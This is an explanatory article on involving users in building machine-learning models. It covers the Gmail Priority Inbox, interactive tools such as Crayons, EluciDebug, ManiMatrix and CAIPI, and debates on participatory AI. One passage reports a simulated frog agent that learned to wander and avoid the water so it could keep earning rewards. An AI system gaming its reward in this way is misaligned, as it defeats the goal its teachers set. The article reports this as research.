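# Involving users across the machine-learning lifecycle

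## How users can take part in building a model

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm works out the rules for a task from examples. The result, a model, turns an input (an email, say) into an output (important or not). Specialists usually do all of this work, and the people who will rely on the model first see it when it is finished. User involvement means letting those people help build it. They can supply examples, correct mistakes, say which properties of the input should count, or judge whether the model is good enough to use. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers, have experimented with this since the early 2000s.

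Some advocates of involving users expect a more accurate model, some expect more satisfied users, and others want a fairer say for the people a model affects. A project can achieve one of these without the others. For example, people may enjoy correcting an email program that never gets any better. Users' clicks may also improve a program a good deal even though those users had no say in what it was for.

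### An email sorter, stage by stage

Builders of a model set a goal, collect data, choose features, train the model, evaluate it, and maintain it once it is in use. In practice, they move back and forth between these lifecycle stages. A program that separates important mail from the rest is a convenient example. Google launched one for Gmail in 2010, and three of its engineers, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explained the choices behind it in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*.

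The first choice is how to define "important". Practitioners, the people with machine-learning training who build or maintain the model, normally decide this. Google's practitioners wanted the sorter to work for new users without setup, so they counted an email as important if its recipient acted on it, such as by opening or replying to it, within a set number of days. This definition is easy to compute, but it is not quite what people mean by the word. Aberdeen and colleagues conceded that many people open a lot of mail that is merely interesting. A user who helped choose the definition could have pointed this out at the start.

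Training then needs examples labeled with the right answers. Google took its labels from people's behavior. Users could also label mail by hand, or contribute odd cases that a log of ordinary behavior rarely contains, such as a genuine invoice from an unfamiliar address.

Features are the properties of an email that the model may take into account. The Gmail engineers picked several hundred, including the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads, recent terms in the subject line, and whether the recipient started the thread. A user might add that any email from her daughter's school is important, regardless of what she does with it. In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) conclude from earlier studies that end users can identify useful features and even enjoy doing it, though this works better with some kinds of data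 than others.

During training, an algorithm adjusts how much weight each feature carries until the model's outputs fit the labels. Practitioners choose the algorithm and its settings, and most users would have little to say about either, but users can say which errors bother them more. The sorter gives every email a score and marks those above a threshold as important. Lowering the threshold buries fewer important messages but puts more unimportant ones at the top of the inbox. With spam, users' preferences are fairly predictable because, as *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) notes, losing a real email is typically worse than seeing a junk one. Aberdeen and colleagues found no such agreement about importance, and they could not infer a person's preference from that person's behavior. They therefore let users adjust their own thresholds, which shifted immediately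 when someone kept correcting messages in the same direction.

Practitioners need to evaluate a model on data it has not seen, so they split their labeled emails into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the development set to compare versions and choose settings such as the threshold, and keep the test set apart to measure how the model does on new cases. This separation guards against a model that has effectively memorized its training emails. It also guards against lucky scores, because a practitioner who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best development score has partly selected for luck. Users can contribute test cases, starting with the emails they would be furious to miss. It is more doubtful whether they should choose the whole test set, since Dudley and Kristensson warn that end users may be particularly ill suited to picking examples that represent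 future data.

The plainest score is accuracy, the share of emails that the model gets right, and it misleads when one class is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test emails are important. A sorter that marks nothing at all is 90% accurate. For this reason researchers often report the F1 score, which combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of the marked emails that really are important, and recall is the share of the important emails that the sorter marked. F1 is their harmonic mean:

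F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low. If 100 emails are important and a sorter marks 80 emails, 60 of them important, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.67. A sorter that marks nothing scores 0. A second sorter that marks 125 emails, 75 of them important, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75, and the same F1 of about 0.67. The first sorter misses 40 important emails and marks 20 trivial ones, while the second misses 25 and marks 50. Because their F1 scores are equal, a user is needed to judge which sorter is better.

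The Gmail figures also depend on who defines the right answer. The sorter was about 80% accurate when measured against its own behavioral definition. Aberdeen and colleagues also checked it against some 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand. A single model for everybody erred on 45% of these, personal models on 38%, and personal models with personal thresholds on 31%. The engineers pointed out that people mostly mark an email when the sorter has got it wrong, so none of these is the error rate on ordinary mail. Still, the fall from 45% to 31% suggests that fitting the sorter to each person reduced mistakes.

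Someone has to accept the model before release, and someone has to notice when it goes wrong afterwards. Companies generally decide when to launch, and users decide whether to keep the feature switched on. When users train a model themselves, Dudley and Kristensson think it most appropriate for the users to decide when to stop, although they cite work in which people typically kept training past the point where the model performed best.

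Gmail's newer sorting divides the work similarly. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, from January 2026, describes AI Inbox, which picks out to-dos and key contacts from signals such as whom a person emails often and what the messages imply about their relationships. Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that it was reaching workplace accounts in the United States by October. Google selects the signals, and users can give feedback or complain through a menu beside each suggested item.

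### Whose input, and what kind

A user, or end user, is a person who relies on a system for their own purposes and is not employed to build it or label data for it. This excludes paid annotators, who may label thousands of strangers' emails and never see the effect in their own inboxes, as well as practitioners. It also excludes people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as a job applicant whose message is ranked last by a recruiter's email sorter. The applicant has no say in how the sorter works, even if the recruiter corrects it regularly.

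A "human in the loop" need not be a user. A table in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) shows who takes part in preparing data, in constructing features and training, and in assessing the model. It lists crowd workers, domain experts (people who know the subject matter), managers of data sources and AI engineers. End users have no entry of their own at any stage, though the text says that evaluation must include them. The categories also overlap. Aberdeen and colleagues reported that people with Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail, but these were about 2,000 Google employees, who were both real email users and colleagues of the team that built the sorter.

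Another distinction is whether users are consciously giving feedback. Google's help page *Importance markers in Gmail* lists the signals Gmail uses to sort mail, including which emails a person opens, answers, stars, archives or deletes. It also tells users they can click the marker beside a message if the marking is wrong, which changes that marking and helps Gmail learn. Those clicks are conscious feedback, while the other signals are behavior that Gmail logs as people use their mail. Even starring an email, which is deliberate, is usually a way to find it again rather than to teach Gmail.

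Logged behavior is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user, but it is an inconsistent guide to what people think. *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance*, from Microsoft Research, compared people's actions on emails with human judgments of how significant the emails were, and found that the two were correlated, more closely for some people than for others. The Gmail engineers gave a manual correction more weight in training than an ordinary action. Amershi and colleagues exclude feedback gathered without the user's knowledge from their subject. That seems right when the question is what people gain by taking part, since people who don't know they are training a model can hardly steer it.

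"Involvement" can mean supplying input that trains the model or helping to design the system around it. People often treat arguments for one as arguments for the other, so it helps to ask which they mean when they claim that users belong at every stage. Priority Inbox users did both. Clicking a marker changed that user's own model but not the purpose of the feature. But users also told Google they wanted to know why it classed certain messages as important, and Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, announced that hovering over the marker would now show an explanation. That request changed the product for everyone without adjusting any model's weights.

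### Relayed comments and fast loops

How often users can give feedback matters, as well as what feedback they can give. In the traditional workflow, practitioners collect data, pick features, try out algorithms and tune them, then show the results to subject experts, whose comments guide the next long round of work. Amershi and colleagues illustrate this with a protein project, which they date to 1998 in an earlier draft. Caruana, a machine-learning researcher, and his collaborators were working with biochemists to group proteins by their helical structure, hoping to develop a taxonomy. The practitioners would compute a grouping and meet with the biochemists, who would object that two proteins belonged together, that two did not, or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners would then adjust the similarity measure to respect these objections and recompute the grouping for the next meeting.

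The work took much longer than anyone had expected. The biochemists' objections shaped each new grouping, but they had too few chances to give them. Frustrated, Caruana and colleagues then wrote algorithms that let a person inspect many alternative groupings and add constraints in one sitting. Caruana told this story in a talk years later, and there was no faster project to compare it with, so it illustrates the delay well but cannot show whether the final taxonomy suffered.

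In interactive machine learning, a person sees the model's output, responds, and immediately sees the updated model, over many small cycles. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates as rapid (they follow the input immediately), focused (they affect one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). This lets someone without technical training work by trial and error.

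Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, their companion paper of the same year, describes Crayons, a tool that implements the idea. Crayons makes classifiers for camera-based interfaces, such as one that follows a hand. The designer loads a few pictures, paints some strokes over the skin in one color and over the background in another, and asks for a classifier. Crayons then colors the whole picture to show how the classifier currently labels it, and the designer paints over any mistakes.

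Fails and Olsen judged that the program had to produce a new classifier within one to three seconds, which ruled out most algorithms. They chose decision trees, which classify pixels through a branching series of yes-or-no questions about color and surroundings. To speed up training, the program considered only cut-off points from the middle fifth of the values for each of about 175 features. The trees learned less well as a result, but Fails and Olsen accepted this because a designer who can correct errors quickly makes up the difference. Corrections could also cause new errors. In their example, extra strokes on a hand fixed the hand but made the next classifier mistake some of the background for skin, which took another round to repair.

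To test the tool, Fails and Olsen gave five briefly trained people four tasks and timed them until their classifiers agreed with a hand-labeled standard on 98% of pixels. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. People who painted a little between frequent checks of the results finished sooner than people who painted laboriously between checks. Fails and Olsen compared these times with an estimate of days or months for hand programming, not with a control group, and they acknowledged that five people are too few for statistical significance. The standard consisted of the training pictures, so the test measured how fast a person can bring a classifier into line on images already on the screen. There was no held-out test set to show how well the classifier would work on new images. The intended users were interface designers who knew no machine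 learning but were building something for others, which puts them somewhere between end users and practitioners.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly learn from human judgments at a pace closer to the protein project's. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. People then compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Many of the people comparing answers are paid annotators who follow the developer's guidelines. A user's thumbs-down may add to the data for a later round of training, but it does not immediately retrain the model.

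## The case for involving users at every stage, and the objections

Amershi and colleagues want the designers of interactive machine-learning systems to bring users in "at all stages" of the design work, a statement that appears on their journal's website but not in the abstract printed with the article. In the early stages they describe, designers explore how people try to interact with a learning system, which can suggest new methods. Later, designers use refinement studies to tune the details of the interface and choose among alternatives.

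The claim is narrower than "at all stages" suggests, because it refers to the stages of designing an interface, not the stages of the model's lifecycle. Nothing in the sentence implies that Gmail's users should have helped define "important". Amershi and colleagues do go further in one respect in the article, arguing that users can take over some of the practitioners' work, such as tuning parameters, as long as designers test each new technique with the people who would use it. But they add that more control and more transparency "do not automatically result in better systems", and that users may not always want them.

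Their evidence is a series of case studies, which they say they selected to highlight the user's role. Examples chosen for that purpose can show that studying users sometimes improves a system, but not how often it does, or whether putting the same effort into collecting more data would have helped as much.

The case for involving users throughout the lifecycle rests on four premises. Three are empirical: users know things that are missing from the data, people do not behave the way learning algorithms assume, and users and models change each other. The fourth, that people deserve a say in systems that affect them, is moral, so experiments cannot refute it.

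### What users know

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores cases from 1 to 20 using public records about the people involved. The workers also hear the caller's account, which the model doesn't use. For a while, a software fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

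The workers evidently had information that the faulty scores did not reflect. Some of it may have come from the county's records, which they could open themselves, so the study does not prove that they knew things that were not in any database. De-Arteaga and colleagues also counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model would have given without the fault, so their results provide little evidence about whether workers can improve on a model that is working correctly.

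De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite decades of studies that found statistical models predict better than human experts. People who see a model's prediction may do better than they did without it, but still worse than the model alone. Users' input will therefore make a model more accurate only if the extra knowledge they contribute outweighs their mistakes.

The system itself can cause some of those mistakes. To ask a user which words matter, it often has to show her the training data or statistics drawn from them. Suppose that "invoice" appears in only four training emails, all of them important. A user who sees this may agree that the word matters, though she would never have suggested it herself. If the model then treats her answer as new evidence, it counts the same four emails twice. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee,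 Peltola and colleagues (2017) warn that this can lead to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. They address this by modelling how a rational user would respond to the display, so that the system can infer what she already knew. This improved predictions in a study where 48 people judged which features mattered for telling positive text from negative. Without such a correction the danger seems real, since Wu, Weld and Heer found in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that letting people modify a model's features did not improve it on average.

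### How much attention users will spend

Many learning algorithms assume an oracle, an ideal person who answers every question correctly and never tires. The assumption matters a great deal in active learning, where the algorithm chooses the examples for a person to label, often the ones it is least sure about. Choosing examples this way can reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. But *Power to the People* describes a study by Cakmak, one of its co-authors, in which people taught a robot this way and found its constant questions annoying. Some said they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching.

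People also praise more than they criticize. Knox and Stone built a simulated frog that users taught to reach water by rewarding or punishing its behavior. Reaching the water ended the task, so the frog could earn no more rewards. A program that tries to maximize its long-term reward can therefore do better by wandering than by arriving, and many such programs learned to avoid the water. Knox and Stone later wrote an algorithm that copes with this bias.

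Findings like these make a good case for watching users before choosing an algorithm. Cakmak's team then tested a robot that asked questions only when its teacher invited them. It learned as fast as the one that asked constantly, and people preferred it. But these results don't show that users should do more of the work, and if people tire and lose track, a designer might reasonably ask less of them.

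*First Steps in Programming* (Blackwell, 2002) offers a way to predict when people will decide that an effort is worth making. Its attention-investment model treats concentration as a currency. Cost is the attention needed to get some work done, and investment is attention spent in the hope of a reward. The pay-off is the future cost that this saves. Risk is the probability that no pay-off arrives, or that the effort creates extra work. In Blackwell's example, a person correcting spelling errors can fix each one by hand or set up a search-and-replace. Search-and-replace is not worth the trouble in a short document. In a long one it saves effort, but it may change words it shouldn't.

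Teaching a model also takes time now in return for an uncertain saving later. Suppose a user spends five seconds a day dealing with a misplaced newsletter, and teaching the sorter to recognize it takes two minutes. If the teaching is certain to work, the user recovers that time in 24 days. If it has an even chance of working, the expected saving halves and the break-even point moves to 48 days. A user who understands the correction button may therefore ignore it because the expected saving is too small.

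Blackwell tried the model out on a computer simulation of the spelling task, which is weak evidence for a theory of what people do with machine learning. Amershi and colleagues still rely on it, but for the opposite purpose. They argue that if people invest attention when they expect a good return, designers should offer richer controls that achieve more than labeling does. The two uses are compatible, since both imply that people will take part where they can see a gain for themselves. They probably won't see one at every stage of the lifecycle.

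The model also predicts that people will put little effort into a shared system, where their corrections mostly help strangers. People are a little more generous than it predicts. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which users contributed more ratings when they could see how much their ratings were worth to the community, and still more when they could see the value to people with similar tastes.

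### Users and models change each other

Amershi and colleagues argue that quick cycles tie the user and the system so closely that nobody can study the system alone. They point to Wekinator, a program for building musical instruments that respond to gestures. A musician pairs movements with sounds, the program learns the connection, and she judges the result by playing it. Students who used Wekinator learned to give it clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognize gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

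"Impossible" is too strong a word for studying the user and the algorithm separately. A practitioner can measure a finished model on a held-out test set without involving a user. But finding out which model a particular person will end up with does require studying the two together. The coupling between them also makes satisfaction difficult to interpret. A student who lowers her standards and likes the result has a model that meets her new standard but not her original one.

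If a model depends on who trains it, it matters which users take part. This hardly affects a personal email sorter, because the person who trains it is also the one who uses it. With a shared model, the volunteers' choices affect everyone else who uses it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI*, point out that an invitation to take part never includes everyone and typically misses the worst-off, such as people with low literacy, little time or no links to the right networks. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adds that work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who they are. A project can partly answer this objection by comparing its volunteers with the people who will use the system, but one that recruits only from its own mailing list probably can't.

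### Who should have a say

The moral argument goes back further, to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers worked with employees on workplace technology to give workers more control over their jobs. Birhane and colleagues note that large American companies took up participatory design in the same period, mainly to make better office products at lower cost. The workshops may have looked similar, but a project that gave workers no more control would have failed only by the Scandinavian researchers' standard.

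Amershi and colleagues also write about democratizing machine learning, by which they mean enabling people to build systems for their own purposes. This is quite different from giving people a say over systems that others use on them. In Allegheny County, the users of the risk score are the call workers, not the families it affects.

Giving users more control can help or harm the people affected by their decisions. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite an analysis of the Allegheny tool which found that the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The call workers reduced it to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool made no significant difference to disparities, but they were comparing decisions made with the tool to the workers' earlier decisions, not to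 those of the algorithm alone. They also cite research in which the users were judges, who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration.

People can also take part without gaining any power. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three activities that are all called participation. Participation as work covers everyone whose labor or behavior supplies data, from paid labelers to drivers whose movements feed Google Maps. Participation as consultation means short engagements, such as a workshop, after which the designers decide what to keep. Participation as justice means a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. They warn of "participation-washing", in which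 an organization presents extractive or token involvement as something better. Clicking the marker in Gmail counts as work under this scheme. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent to such work, let people opt out, and compensate those who do it.

Sloane and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect little more than work and consultation from commercial products. A software company profits by spreading a product to new settings without a matching rise in costs, but a partnership with the people in each setting costs money every time. As the product spreads, the people its makers first consulted have less influence over it. Sloane and colleagues argue from examples rather than budget data, but their reasoning seems sound.

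*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It grades existing ways of gathering input on a scale from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers counts as consultation in every respect. The developer sets the aims, and participants can influence only how an existing model is adjusted. Public voting on a model's principles rates slightly higher.

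Suresh and colleagues conclude that foundation models have a "participatory ceiling" because companies have little incentive to share control and because people have to argue in the abstract about a model meant for every purpose. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but she has less to go on when asked whether a chatbot should value being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

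Suresh and colleagues' remedy is to move most participation closer to particular uses. In a middle layer, called the subfloor, organizations within one field would share data, audits and rules. In the surface layer, the people affected by a specific tool would help decide whether to adopt it. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and each clinic's patients and staff could still reject the software. Their example cases are hypothetical, though they discussed them with experts in each field.

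More recent work mostly accepts the problem and looks for ways around it. *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on the Scandinavian tradition, treats scale as partly a question of resources, since commercial AI needed heavy investment to grow and participation will need its own infrastructure. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls for involving residents when a city commissions and buys a system, as well as when it collects feedback afterwards. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a technical approach in which participants contribute specialized language models and a larger system combines them, for instance by sending each question to a suitable model or having several models debate it. The results indicate that such systems can rival centrally built ones. However, the contributed models had been released by academic researchers, so the experiment does not show that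 a patient group or a tenants' association could contribute one.

Pandey and Saxena doubt that better procedures will be enough. They analyzed 22 documents about three public systems in the United States. Allegheny County reported six project meetings with the community, but the outside participants named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents showed the families taking part. Pandey and Saxena call the general pattern a "legibility trap", in which agencies record input that fits their categories, such as attendance figures and questions about data, but not the objection that the system should not exist.

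Oakland, California, did better because its law requires the city council to consider the advice of a civilian privacy commission, and to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, before approving surveillance technology. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to supply documents the commission requested.

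The legibility trap may explain too much, because Pandey and Saxena treat Allegheny as an example of it and Oakland as a partial escape that doesn't count against the theory. It is unclear what evidence would count against it. Their comparison of the two places is more useful, because it suggests a test that outsiders can apply, which is whether the people consulted could have changed or stopped the decision. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) applies a similar test to a collection of 131 participatory projects, including only those that document a way for people to influence decisions. User testing without such influence does not qualify, so many of the studies that Amershi and colleagues recommend would be excluded.

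Sometimes people have power because they hold what developers need. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labeled 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, then kept the recordings from companies so they could decide for themselves what to build. Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation has limits even when it goes well, because exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, in which citizens have rights and decision-makers answer to them.

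### Several claims in one phrase

Advocates of involving users at every stage hope for three distinct benefits: accuracy, a better experience for users, and legitimacy. Legitimacy requires that the people affected had a real chance to shape the decisions.

Research on ordinary software suggests that user participation can bring some of these benefits without others. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that participation was minimally to moderately beneficial, with more effect on people's attitudes and behavior than on productivity. They recommend designing participation to suit the goal. Users should feel psychologically involved if the goal is acceptance, but improving productivity requires developers to learn what users know about the work.

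Involving users can also bring several benefits at once. In *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, an experiment involving a payroll input screen, people with more say in decisions felt that the process was fairer, were more satisfied with the outcome, and performed better. But feeling that a process is fair doesn't show that users influenced it, because people may feel heard by a company that has already made its decision.

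Each version of the claim therefore needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Studying users leads to better interfaces | A comparison of interfaces designed with and without user studies |
| Users' input makes a model more accurate | Scores on a held-out test set, with and without the input |
| Users are happier with a system they can correct | Satisfaction and continued use, compared with a version they cannot correct |
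| Users find faults that practitioners miss | The faults that each group finds in the same system |
| The people affected have a fair say | Records of who could change or stop a decision, and whether they ever did |

Legitimacy is the hardest of these to document. Birhane and colleagues warn that gains such as empowerment are gradual and intangible, and that a cost-benefit analysis can make worthwhile involvement look wasteful. That is a fair criticism of cost-benefit analysis, but a team that claims to have shared power should still be able to name a decision that changed because users were involved.

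Evidence from one lifecycle stage does not necessarily apply to another. A user who is good at spotting wrong labels may be bad at choosing a representative test set. A team setting the goal cannot use accuracy to decide whether the goal is right, because the goal determines which answers count as correct. For example, a user who rejected Google's definition of important mail would have had no reason to value a sorter that applied it accurately.

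## How a user's input changes a model

When a user clicks "important" on an email, a program has to turn the click into numbers before it can change the model. The program might add the email to the training examples, raise the weight of a single word, or lower the threshold for marking mail as important. The choice determines how many other emails the correction affects, how long it lasts, and whether the user can undo it.

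### Labels and word counts

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball. It uses Naive Bayes, an old and simple method for sorting text whose model is little more than a table of word counts. Kulesza and colleagues chose this method because it can incorporate a correction immediately and because users can understand how it sorts messages.

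For a message d and a folder c, the model calculates

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the folder's share of all the labeled messages. Pr(d | c) is the probability of the message's words if it belongs in that folder, which the model gets by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words, as if each appeared independently of the others. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The probability of a single word is

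Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labeled messages, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The virtual count p, normally 1, prevents a word that has never appeared in a folder from having a probability of zero. The model multiplies the word probabilities together, so a single zero would cancel the evidence from all the other words.

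Suppose each folder holds five messages with 90 words in total, the vocabulary has 10 words, and "period" occurs three times in each folder. The word's probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 90) = 0.04 in both, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Now the user files a new ten-word message under hockey, and two of its words are "period". The hockey probability rises to 6/110, or about 0.055, so the word now favors hockey by about 1.4 to 1. Hockey also now has six of the eleven messages, which shifts the odds on every future message slightly towards hockey. The label also adds to the counts of the message's other eight words, including any unrelated to the sport.

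A label therefore leaves the reason for the correction open. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who files a colleague's message about hockey under sports and has to hope that the program picks up on the topic and not the sender. Feature-level feedback lets her name the word. In EluciDebug she drags up a bar for "period" in the hockey folder, which raises p there. Going from 1 to 11 adds ten virtual occurrences:

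(11 + 3) / (20 + 90) = 14/110 ≈ 0.127

The probability in baseball is still 0.04, so the word now favors hockey by about 3.2 to 1. If the word appears twice in a message, the model multiplies the two ratios and gets about 10 to 1. Every other word in the hockey folder becomes slightly less probable, because the denominator has grown from 100 to 110.

This boost fades as labels accumulate. With ten times the data, "period" occurs 30 times among 900 words in each folder. Its probability is then 41/920 in hockey and 31/910 in baseball, and the odds drop to about 1.3 to 1, even though nothing in the new messages contradicted the user. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating p when the labels change, to keep the ratio of virtual to real occurrences constant. The p for "period" in hockey rises to 110 and the folder's virtual total to 200, which gives 140/1,100, or 0.127 again. Rescaling the baseball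 counts too returns the odds to 3.2 to 1.

After rescaling, the user's statement multiplies a word's frequency in the data by a fixed factor. If "period" turned out to be rare in later hockey messages, its probability there would fall, but the threefold boost would remain. This is useful if the user knows something that can't be learned from the messages. If she was wrong, further labels will never correct the mistake, so she has to notice it and use the undo button. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, people who could give both kinds of feedback improved their classifiers more per action than people who could only label.

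### The cost of each kind of error

A user can also change a program's decisions while leaving the model's probabilities alone. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that an item belongs to class i, and let Cost<sub>ij</sub> be the penalty for labeling it j when it is really i. The expected cost, or risk, of choosing label j is

Risk<sub>j</sub> = sum over i of p<sub>i</sub> × Cost<sub>ij</sub>

and the program picks the label with the lowest risk. Consider a junk filter for which throwing away a real email (a false alarm) costs 9, letting junk through (a miss) costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that an email is junk is p, throwing it away has a risk of 9 × (1 − p) and keeping it has a risk of p. The first is smaller only when p is above 0.9, so an email that is 80% likely to be junk stays in the inbox. With equal costs the threshold would be 0.5. Only the ratio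 matters, and costs of 90 and 10 would give the same result as 9 and 1.

The calculation requires accurate probabilities, so about nine in ten of the emails that the filter rates at 0.9 should be junk. Users must also give a number for how much each outcome would annoy them, and a problem with six classes has 36 combinations of true and predicted class to rate.

*Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes ManiMatrix, a program that works out the costs from simpler requests. It shows a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many items of each true class the model assigned to each predicted class. If the table shows six cloudy days classified as rainy, the user can click a down arrow to ask for five. ManiMatrix calculates which changes in the costs would move that count in the requested direction, then searches for the size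 of change that alters it by exactly one. Other cells usually change as well. If ManiMatrix finds no suitable change, it reports that the request is infeasible.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ManiMatrix on 16 people at a software company, comparing it with an interface in which they typed in the costs themselves. Tasks averaged 104 seconds with ManiMatrix and 142 seconds with the other interface. The tables also improved more with ManiMatrix, moving toward the assigned goal by 14.4% of all items, compared with 9.7%. People made about 88 adjustments per task with ManiMatrix, compared with 14, and still ran into about five infeasible requests per task.

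All 16 participants had worked on a machine-learning project before, so they were closer to practitioners than to end users. The experimenters also set the goals, so although the study shows that people can reach a given balance of errors faster with ManiMatrix, it doesn't show whether they would know which balance they wanted. To guard against overfitting, ManiMatrix classified each item with a model trained on all the others. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expected the adjustments to carry over to new items, but they measured success on the same table that participants were adjusting.

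### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so they did well. More records of the same kind would have strengthened the pattern. A doctor who spotted the problem needed a way to correct how the model used asthma in its predictions.

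*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a method that turns users' corrections into extra training examples. CAIPI chooses an unlabeled example, predicts its label, and highlights the parts that mattered most to the prediction. It finds these parts with LIME, which alters the example many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the user marks them.

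Suppose a junk filter correctly rejects an email but highlights the word "Tuesday" as a reason. The user marks the word as irrelevant, and the CAIPI method makes copies of the email in which other words replace "Tuesday", all still labeled as junk. These copies are counterexamples to the rule that "Tuesday" indicates junk. If the user marks two words and CAIPI makes three copies for each, the training set gains six examples. CAIPI works with any type of model because it changes only the training data.

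Teso and Kersting tried the counterexamples on 70,000 pictures of clothing with a small gray patch added to one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained without corrections was 48% accurate on the test pictures. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, with the patch's shade randomized, raised this to 82%. But the corrections came from a simulated user who made no mistakes and covered the entire training set, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what a person could achieve by marking pictures one at a time.

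Some models also respond to corrections much better than others. On an artificial task in which two rules fitted the data equally well, counterexamples had little effect on a classifier that spread its weight over many features, but they clearly redirected a similar classifier that favored using only a few.

Users can correct a bad reason only if they notice it. In a separate study, 17 students followed the training of a classifier that was supposed to look at the top two corners of an image. When they saw only its predictions, six believed it had learned the right rule. When they saw the same predictions with explanations that settled on the correct corners, 11 did, and when the explanations pointed to the wrong pixels, only two did. The students did not correct anything themselves, so the study is evidence only that explanations help people detect a problem.

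Ross and colleagues put the correction into the training objective instead. An expert marks the parts of an example that should not matter, using a grid A that contains 1 for an irrelevant part and 0 for everything else. Training then minimizes

loss = error in the answers + λ₁ × sum of (A × input gradient)² + λ₂ × sum of (weights)²

The input gradient measures how much the model's output (the sum of its log probabilities over the classes) would change if one part of the input changed slightly. The middle term is the penalty for wrong reasons. When λ₁ is 1,000, a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.2 adds 40 to the loss, and halving the gradient reduces this to 10. Unmarked pixels add nothing. The last term keeps the weights small, which is a standard guard against overfitting.

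On handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading patch, test accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalizing the model for using the patch restored accuracy to the ordinary level. On a simpler task that either of two rules could solve, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the model from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included some of them.

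Choosing λ₁ is difficult. If it is too small, the model keeps relying on the misleading patch, and if it is too large, the penalty outweighs the term for correct answers and the model does no better than guessing. Practitioners would normally pick the value that scores best on a development set, but if that set contains the same patch, a model that relies on it will score well. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

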